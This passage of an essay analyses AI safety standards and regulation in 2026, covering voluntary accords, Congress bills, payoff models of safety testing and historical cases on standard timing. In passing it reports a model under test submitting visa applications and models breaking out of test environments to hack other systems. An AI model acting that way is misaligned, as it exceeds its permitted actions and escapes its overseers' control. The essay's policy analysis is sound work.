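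Local opposition helped to block or delay $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. About $46 billion of that was for projects that were delayed and might still go ahead. Residents objected to noise, water use, higher electricity bills and the effect on house prices. A developer with the most accurate and best-tested models in the industry could still meet the same objections. A standard for AI accuracy would almost certainly not help to address them, though standards for water use and noise might.

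### The fall in AI shares

AI-linked shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the falls could easily be mistaken for a trust crisis. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent to 24,315. That was about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

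Lost trust in AI doesn't explain the timing of the large drop in tech stocks. The Nasdaq reached its record in October, three months after the Hugging Face break-in and after LASST had sued. California sued 11 days after the drop. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. The first two worries are about debt and profit, and an investor could have them while still believing that AI companies are honest and their models safe.

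If investors did lose trust in AI developers, the cost could be much larger than most fines. One extra percentage point of interest on a $10 billion loan for data centres costs $100 million a year. American law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their main risks. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a danger, but the nonprofits' suit shows that opponents will quote a company's disclosures against it.

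Public opinion probably contributed to the fall through the politics of data centres, since most Americans opposed building new ones. It is impossible to tell from share prices how much it contributed, because all three worries reached the market at the same time. Chipmakers shared the loss with the developers whose products people disliked, although chipmakers have no control over how accurate a chatbot is or how honestly its developer reports incidents.

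## What pushes companies and governments towards early standards

Lawsuits and wary insurers give AI companies some reason to want clearer rules. But rules take time and money, and a company that wants to test its models more thoroughly can start right away without them, though it can't make its competitors do the same by itself.

### Why a company may want to be bound

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for $20 billion of profit a year. Full safety testing costs each $2 billion and delays its models. If both test fully, or both cut their testing, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts, it launches first and takes $14 billion of the $20 billion. Each company that cuts also has a one-in-five chance each year of causing a serious incident, which would cost both companies $15 billion each because customers blame the whole industry. Each company that cuts therefore adds an average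 of $3 billion a year to the losses of both.

The table gives each company's average profit in billions of dollars a year.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 8, B 8 | A 1, B 11 |
| A cuts testing | A 11, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

Company A earns $3 billion more by cutting its testing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore cut testing and earn $4 billion each, instead of the $8 billion each would earn if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless. A rule that made both companies test would raise each one's earnings by $4 billion a year.

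Most of that value comes from spillovers, the losses that one company's incident causes the other. If an incident cost only the company that caused it, both companies could cut their testing and still earn $7 billion each, so the rule would be worth only $1 billion. Companies that expect to share the blame for a competitor's failure have the most to gain from a rule that binds that competitor.

To work, the rule has to define full testing, or A could run a partial test and call it full. Someone has to be able to check whether A complied, and the expected penalty has to exceed the $3 billion A gains by breaking the rule. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be above $6 billion, and if they catch one in ten, above $30 billion. California's top fine for a developer that breaks its own safety framework is $1 million per violation. Blocking the release of an untested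 model would probably deter A much better than a fine, since A profits from cutting testing mainly by launching earlier.

Companies that compete for years can also punish each other for breaking promises. If B responded to A's cheating by cutting its own testing from then on, A would gain $3 billion once and lose $4 billion in every later year. A would then do better to keep its promise if, each year, the competition had at least a 43 per cent chance of continuing for another year. This is probably the best argument for voluntary commitments. But the threat works only if B can see that A has cheated, and developers keep much of their safety work secret. A also has to expect a long competition. A developer that thinks its next model will win the race outright has little reason to fear retaliation.

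In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, US Senator Adam Schiff of California (2026) welcomes AI companies' requests for regulation. He likes the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies, but wants a law requiring every company to accept them.

Companies can also ask for a rule for less admirable reasons, such as preventing a stricter one. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft is much weaker than a bill already before Congress and arguably makes it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic may have thought that a modest bill had a better chance of passing. Either way, we can infer little from a company's request for regulation about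 how strict it wants the rules to be.

### Where the pressure comes from

Incidents have had the most direct effect. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. (President Trump has ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

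Incidents have also prompted members of Congress to act. In November, three members of the House of Representatives published the outline of an AI safety bill. One of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

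Staff have pressed their employers too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Chief executives and chief scientists also signed, so signing probably took little courage compared with resigning. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports both warnings. They came from only two people at large companies, but both had seen work that outsiders can't see.

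Differences between state laws give companies a reason to want one national rule. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives it 72 hours. A company can obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours, which costs it little, but complying with fifty different definitions of an incident would be much more expensive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, presented uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A statement in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* makes the same case.

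That hope has since faded. The July bill would have overridden state law on three specific functions, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. But by December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A company that asked for a single federal rule could end up having to follow both federal and state rules.

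Public demand is real but less precise. Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, Transformer, commissioned a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a new movement called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Neither is a demand for standards as such. An accuracy standard for medical chatbots, for example, would not slow the development of more powerful models.

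The last pressure comes from the companies' own wish to slow down without falling behind competitors. The Straits Times reports that on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the idea. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and called for national and international standards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that six days later OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. Releasing products isn't the same as training a more powerful model, so OpenAI did not necessarily break its word. But its behaviour fits the payoff table, where a company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still keep racing until everyone does.

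### What companies have agreed so far

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He wanted the industry to pay for most of it, so that the organisation could afford first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. If one body tested every model in the same way, companies would have a shared way to measure and check their models.

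In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to have it running by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports did not describe any enforcement powers.

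The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government. That makes their plan quite different from FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency and to which brokers who deal with the American public must belong by law. An AI developer could apparently refuse to join the new authority, or leave when a test went badly.

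The White House accord is further along. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document with four commitments. Each company would:

- adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems;
- have outsiders evaluate its work;
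- have an independent committee of its board review progress.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start.

In early December, the task force and the six companies agreed the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. LaCasse,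 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

The accord therefore leaves a lot to each company. Six companies could each hire a different auditor in December and write different minimum standards in January, and all would comply with the accord. The timing is also awkward, because the auditors are due before the companies' own minimum standards and possibly before the new authority exists to certify auditors or tell them what to test. If the authority does produce a common standard, the auditors could start using it, and the two schemes together would achieve much more than either would alone.

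In early December, AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. King Charles had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They also don't yet work as a standard, because nobody can test whether a model is "honest" until somebody defines the word.

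The UK AI Security Institute works on the less visible problem of how to run the tests. It coordinates the international network of government institutes that published July's best-practice document on evaluation. Since 2024 it has also offered Inspect, free software that lets different laboratories run the same test in the same way. The institute tests models itself, as it did with the simulated attack on a corporate network, but it isn't a regulator and can't make a company hand over a model. July's document covers AI agents only briefly, although agents caused the worst of this year's incidents.

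The table applies the four-part test to all five.

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | Definition | Measure | Threshold | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal | Taken up by three companies | For the new body to write | One body tests every model | For the new body to set | The new body |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned launch by early 2027 | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not yet written | Auditors it certifies |
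| White House accord | Signed, first deadlines on 31 December | Shared list of controls | Company's choice | Company's choice | Auditor the company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles | Signed | Broad aims only | None | None | None announced |
| UK institute's best practice | Partly published | Shared terms for testing | Partly shared | None | The institute, where companies cooperate |

Companies have made the most progress on promising that someone will check their models. They have made the least progress on agreeing on a threshold for release, which would force some of them to hold back a model they want to release.

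### Three bills in Congress

A law could impose the penalty that voluntary schemes lack. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would leave to companies and private auditors.

| Bill | Who tests | Who sets the standard | Who can block a release |
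|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | The government, if a model is dangerous |

Suppose a new model makes it much easier for novices to build a biological weapon. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator could discover this before the company used the model, even internally, compare the result with a government limit, and report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could stop the release. Under the MONITOR Act, a private organisation would do the testing, and the company could not release the model until the regulator approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private organisation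 would also examine the company's work, but there would be no federal limit on how much extra help a model could give a novice. The government could still step in, but it would have to argue that this particular model was dangerous rather than show that it exceeded a limit.

FRONTIER is the oldest of the three, and its July version would set stricter requirements for larger companies. Any developer that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model would have to publish information about it and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The very largest would need continuous assessment by licensed verifiers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). A Commerce Department official would license the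 verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The revision may have changed some of this.

SAFE AI is the only one of the three that directly addresses the wish to slow down together. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, effectively letting it ban fully automated AI research. SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Hashim and colleagues, who clearly favour strict rules, consider it the strongest of the three.

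But most of SAFE AI would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the government would have emergency powers almost immediately, but the companies' other duties would start in September 2028. FRONTIER went from its first version to a substantially revised one in about four months, so it is hard to guess which risks a list written in 2027 would miss by September 2028.

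None of the bills is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are asking experts for comments. It is the only one with formal support from both parties, and its one Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a month before the current Congress ends. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help, but the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

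### What pushes the other way

President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and has called warnings about its risks "hoaxes". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, the vice president used the signing of the accord to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so the administration has kept the option of going further. Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

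Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies already have to satisfy officials before a major release, but there is no published threshold, so officials can be stricter with one model than with the next. Even a company that dislikes regulation could reasonably prefer a written rule.

Competition with China is the most serious objection to a rule that binds only American companies. Suppose developers A and B both test fully, and a Chinese developer outside the rule takes $1 billion a year from each. They would still earn $7 billion each, compared with the $4 billion they earn when both cut their testing. With these numbers, the rule is worth having unless the outsider takes more than $4 billion from each. Governments also worry about military power, which the table leaves out,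 and Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

The objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. Reporting incidents in a common format would hardly slow an American developer, but a limit on how fast its models may improve could make it lose a lot of ground to Chinese companies if they had no such limit. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Such oversight could meet the objection, but only if the countries with the leading developers took part and could check one another.

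Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, objects mainly to alarm about AI's dangers. On 14 September its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and said the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, which is a reason to discount his view of a slowdown but doesn't make him wrong about the science. Huang doesn't oppose every commitment. At the White House he told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned", and Nvidia signed both the Dumfries House Principles and the White House accord. The accord costs a chipmaker very little because it lets each company set its own limits.

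The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, although three of the eight companies graded in the AI Safety Index are Chinese. Canada's Cohere has not signed either, and its chief executive has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In the payoff table, one company outside the rule is enough to make the others reconsider. Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, but a competitor would find it very hard to show that Microsoft had broken them.

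The pressure for standards has faded before. In 2023, OpenAI called for licences for powerful models, and governments held a summit on AI safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the mood then changed so much that the federal government opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. This year's incidents have revived the demand, but the accord's signatories have so far accepted only deadlines with no stated penalty for missing them.

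## Whether to set standards early or wait

Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire auditors before anyone has written a common standard for those auditors to apply. The argument's fifth premise is that setting standards early would do more to prevent a crisis of trust than waiting. Early rules don't guarantee trust, as GM food showed in Europe. Whether they are better than late ones depends mostly on how likely an early standard is to be wrong and how hard it would be to fix.

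### Two dilemmas about timing

The British scholar Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, governments can still change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, millions of cars were already on the road when a chemist traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s.

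In November 2026, Singer and colleagues described a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had described it in almost the same terms in February. In Collingridge's dilemma the technology becomes hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds that the rules can too.

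Good timing is possible despite both dilemmas. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of cases and finds that governments often managed new technologies well when the way they caused harm was familiar, as with smoke from a new kind of factory. Governments also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment. They struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm and with loosely defined technologies, a group in which the article includes AI.

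However, AI shares some features with the easier cases. Thieves could steal a model's files much as they steal other files, so a security standard could borrow heavily from existing ones. And just as nuclear power has a limited number of plants, frontier AI has only a handful of developers, though thousands of other companies build products on their models.

### The case for waiting

Committees may not yet know how to measure what they want to standardise. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and used fairness in language models as their test case. A fairness standard would have to choose between competing definitions of fairness, discrimination laws differ between countries, and making a model fairer can make it less accurate. They conclude that formal standards bodies should deal with well-established "trailing-edge"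 issues and leave the "leading edge" to faster partners. Fairness is unusually contested, so their case study is weaker evidence against a standard for something like recording how many times a tester ran a test.

A standard can also be out of date when it appears. ISO and IEC published a specification on unwanted bias in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch, but it does not specifically cover language models. The EU's first harmonised AI standard took more than three years from the Commission's request. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, points out that AI capabilities change significantly every few months. It still describes good standards as achievable, and it mentions that industry has asked standards bodies to move faster.

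The third worry is lock-in, in which people keep using a poor standard because switching is too much trouble. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how its inventor rearranged the letters to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. By the 1890s, better machines had largely removed that problem, and a rival keyboard had a row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. But typists had begun to learn touch typing on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines started to offer it too.

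David attributes the lock-in to three conditions:

- **Interrelated parts:** a keyboard is worth more to an employer if typists already know it.
- **Economies of scale:** each new QWERTY typist makes QWERTY a better choice for the next employer and the next typist.
- **Investments that are hard to reverse:** makers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain their fingers.

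He compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. In a simple version, the urn starts with one red ball and one blue one, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two-thirds. After two reds it is three-quarters. With stronger feedback, one colour eventually makes up almost all the balls, and chance in the early draws can determine which.

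David's account depends on QWERTY being the worse keyboard. He cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which typists repaid the cost of retraining on the rival Dvorak layout within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes later laboratory experiments in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of a market staying with an inferior product.

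The dispute continues. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong support for David's side, but *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) says that David's article entrenched two misconceptions in many people's minds. QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad standards, though it is better evidence that a standard can outlast the problem it was meant to solve.

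AI safety standards only partly meet David's conditions. Two companies can use different safety tests and their models will still work, whereas a train can't run on track of the wrong gauge. The closest equivalent of the typists would be auditors and compliance staff, who would have to retrain if a standard changed. Legislators might also have written the old standard into law by then.

### A network standard that lost

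Another danger is that users may choose an alternative to the official standard, as happened with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, describes how an ISO committee set out in the late 1970s to write a complete set of standards that would let computers from different makers exchange data. Governments and the largest computer companies backed it. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that used OSI, starting in August 1990. By the early 1990s the project had nearly stalled, and users were choosing TCP/IP, the simpler protocols that still run the internet.

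Russell blames OSI's formal openness, which let any interested party join, including companies with reasons to slow the work down. Delegates argued over whether to write "you will comply" or "you should comply". Computer scientists and telephone engineers could not agree on the basic way to send data, so the committee included both groups' methods, which made the standard larger and more complicated.

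Other accounts put more weight on practical use. PC Gamer's *The internet as we know it emerged out of the protocol wars* notes that engineers built and tested TCP/IP while still developing it, whereas OSI's designers wrote the specification first. In *OSI*, the internet engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) considers Russell's history accurate but thinks TCP/IP's early lead in users mattered a great deal, because a network is more useful when more people are on it.

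OSI's loss to TCP/IP is evidence against trying to write a complete standard before anyone has used part of it. It doesn't show that governments should have stayed out or waited. The US military published TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, four years before OSI's basic model became an international standard. The military also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and from January 1983 its contractors had to use it to stay connected.

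TCP/IP also became hard to change later. Its designers had not foreseen some of its limits on addresses. In 1992, internet engineers rebelled when their leaders suggested borrowing a solution from OSI. The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but by 2013 it carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic.

### The case for acting early

If nobody sets a standard, companies develop their own methods and then have reasons to keep them. This happened with American fire hydrants. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004) explains that manufacturers patented their own hose connections, and that the differences protected them from competition. By 1904 the country had about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling. Fire insurers and the National Fire Protection Association had called for a national standard, with little success. A publication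 of the agency that is now NIST links incompatible couplings to losses in Boston's great fire of 1872.

In February 1904, a fire broke out in Baltimore's business district. Fire engines arrived by train from Washington within hours, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. The National Fire Protection Association set a standard the following year, but most cities had already installed hydrants that did not meet it. By 1914 only 287 of 8,000 cities and towns complied, and in 2004 only 18 of the 48 largest cities fully did. Oakland still had non-standard hydrants in 1991, when a fire killed 25 people and some visiting crews could not connect their hoses. The couplings were only one of many problems in these fires, and crews can now carry adaptors, but an earlier standard would have cost much less to adopt.

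Frontier developers' safety frameworks already use different names and levels for dangerous capabilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* credits this variety with letting companies experiment, but says it also makes their methods hard to compare. Renaming a risk level costs much less than replacing physical equipment such as fire hydrants, but the cost will rise as companies build tests, train staff and sign contracts around their own levels.

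Supporters of early standards also say that legislators write bad rules in the rush after a disaster. The US Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008, after the toy recalls of 2007. Its lead limits and testing requirements covered nearly all children's products, including ordinary books and youth motorbikes. The safety agency postponed much of the testing within months, and Congress eased the rules for some of these products in 2011. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes clumsy laws against cloning that researchers easily got around. No disaster had preceded those laws, so haste after a disaster isn't the only cause of bad rules.

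The hydrant standard is evidence on the other side. The association finished it within two years of the Baltimore fire, and its specifications were still current in 2004. The engineering problem was simple, and experts had been calling for a solution before the fire. That suggests drafting AI standards now, even where governments aren't ready to adopt them, to avoid starting from nothing after a serious incident.

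### When acting now is worth it

Suppose a standard would bring a benefit of 10 in its first year. If a committee sets it now, there is a 40 per cent chance that it is wrong and someone has to correct it, at a cost of *C*. Waiting a year gives up the benefit of 10 but cuts the chance of a mistake to 10 per cent. Acting now is better when

10 − 0.4*C* > −0.1*C*, or *C* < 10/0.3, which is about 33.

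If correcting a mistake would mean a loss of 10, acting now is worth 6 and waiting is worth −1. If the loss would be 60, acting now is worth −14 and waiting is worth −6. So a standard with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong can still be worth setting if the loss from correcting it is small.

The result depends heavily on how much people learn by waiting. If another year cut the chance of a mistake only to 30 per cent, acting now would be better at any cost below 100. But if a wrong standard brought no benefit in its first year, the expected benefit would fall from 10 to 6, and the cost below which acting now is better would fall from 33 to 20.

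*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of regulation, distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. A committee can learn how to improve an incident-reporting form by reading the first hundred reports companies submit, but it won't learn much by delaying the form for a year.

A third choice is to run a trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and finds that a company can learn things from a cheap pilot that it can't learn by waiting, without committing to adoption. Suppose a voluntary trial of the standard brings a benefit of 4, leads to a loss of 5 from correcting it if it is wrong, and lowers the chance of a later mistake to 5 per cent.

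| Cost of correcting the full standard | Act now | Run a trial | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 30 | −2 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 60 | −14 | −1 | −6 |

With these numbers, the trial is always better than waiting, and it is better than acting now if a correction costs more than about 23. But a trial has these advantages only if its organisers can in practice stop or change it afterwards.

### What could come first

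The calculation favours starting with standards that are useful immediately and cheap to change.

| Standard | Cost of correcting a mistake | What another year of waiting would teach | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report format | Low, if old reports stay readable | Little without real reports | Now |
| Auditor qualifications | Moderate | Little about independence, more about skills | Now, with early review |
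| Disclosure of test conditions | Low | Little | Now |
| Fixed capability thresholds | High | Possibly a lot | Trial first |

A common incident report format would record what the system did, what it had permission to do, who was harmed and how the company found out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, calls for such reporting because it would provide evidence for later decisions. Deciding what counts as an incident is difficult, as California's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished cases shows. A narrow definition would leave some cases unreported, while a very broad one would produce so many reports that the serious cases would be hard to find.

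Early choices about reporting may also last. Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions on how to classify incident reports to affect how it manages AI risk for years. This is a good reason to collect slightly more information than needed at first, because officials can ignore the extra fields but can't recover information that nobody recorded.

*Auditor qualifications* are urgent because companies are already hiring auditors. Other industries have long had rules on independence, such as a ban on auditors auditing companies they own shares in. Required skills are harder to specify. A rule requiring a particular certificate could exclude the hackers who are best at breaking a model's safeguards, and people who had paid for the certificate would then defend the rule. A practical test of skill would be easier to update.

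*Disclosure of test conditions* would require developers to state how many attempts a model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Readers need these details to interpret a score. Companies may object that publishing their methods would help attackers or let developers train models for the test. Companies could address both concerns by publishing the conditions and keeping the questions secret.

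*Fixed capability thresholds* are a harder case. A threshold might limit how much a model may improve novices' success in a simulated biological attack. One that is too strict keeps a useful model off the market, while one that is too loose lets a company legally release a dangerous model, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded it. If correcting such mistakes costs 60, the basic calculation favours waiting.

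But the basic calculation leaves out the harm that could occur while waiting. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, during the year, an incident causes a loss of 150 that even a crude threshold would have prevented. This adds 15 to the expected loss from waiting, the limit rises from 33 to about 83, and acting now becomes the better choice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden, irreversible change favour early action. In AI, both the learning and the danger may be moving fast, so the climate result doesn't show whether to wait.

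Companies already use their own thresholds, and postponing a common one leaves those in place, including any that a company has quietly loosened. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes agreeing first on a list of early warning capabilities through the industry's Frontier Model Forum, then refining it through national or international standards bodies. Developers could attach provisional limits to that list. Exceeding a limit would trigger more testing instead of an automatic ban, which would make a badly chosen number much easier to correct. Even an imperfect limit can be useful, as the FDA's limit for gluten has been.

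The fifth premise is therefore convincing for reporting, disclosure and auditor independence. Whether it is convincing for capability thresholds depends on how likely a disaster is before standards are set, which nobody can estimate well.

### Expiry dates and scheduled revision

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to prefer decisions that people can reverse or correct, instead of trying to predict a technology's effects. Standards bodies can make standards easier to correct by giving them an expiry date or a scheduled revision. A standard with an expiry date lapses on that date unless someone renews it, whereas a scheduled revision requires a committee to review the standard by a set date but keeps it in force in the meantime.

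ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, which is a long time in AI. If a standard has a 30 per cent chance of becoming outdated each year, it has about an 83 per cent chance of becoming outdated within five years. A yearly review would catch most of these cases sooner, but it would also take up more of experts' time and give lobbyists more opportunities to influence the standard.

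Expiry is the stronger protection against an outdated rule, because the rule lapses unless someone renews it. It is also riskier, because if a committee renewing a standard ran as late as the European one did with its AI standards, companies would be left with no standard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of rules for pausing AI, notes that each kind of rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. Similarly, a committee may have to accept a worse text to meet a fixed deadline, or finish late if it insists on a good one.

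Different parts of one standard can have different lifetimes. The definition of an incident could stay in force until a committee changes it, with a review every two years. A numerical capability threshold could expire after twelve months, with a short extension if the committee is late. A serious incident, or a benchmark on which every model scores nearly 100 per cent, could trigger an earlier review. When a standard changes, auditors would need to accept both the old and new versions for a few months so that companies don't have to repeat all their tests at once.

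Another of Collingridge's remedies was to make a technology less sensitive to mistakes. Fire engines near the border between Maryland and Washington carry adaptors because the two places still have different hydrants. Software that converts old AI incident reports into a new format could similarly let regulators start with an imperfect form without losing the first years of data.

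## Who should write and check the standards

A well-timed standard can still mislead people if the wrong organisation writes or checks it. The fifth premise also assumes that standards would produce deserved trust, which they can do only if careful companies are more likely to pass than careless ones. If both pass equally often, a certificate is useless to buyers. If careless companies are the most eager to get one, buyers who look for it will do worse than buyers who ignore it.

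### Four arrangements

Someone has to write a standard, check whether companies meet it, pay for the work and punish those that fail. The table shows four ways of dividing these jobs.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who checks | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | A trade association | The company, or an auditor it hires | Member companies | The association, by expelling members |
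| Self-regulatory organisation under government supervision | The organisation, with government approval | Its own examiners | Members, through compulsory fees | The organisation, with appeal to the government |
| Independent audit standards board | A board of auditors, regulators, companies and members of the public | Outside auditors using the board's methods | Companies, public funds or both | Regulators and courts |
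| Government regulator | An agency | Its inspectors, or auditors it licenses | Taxpayers or companies | The agency, by fining companies or blocking products |

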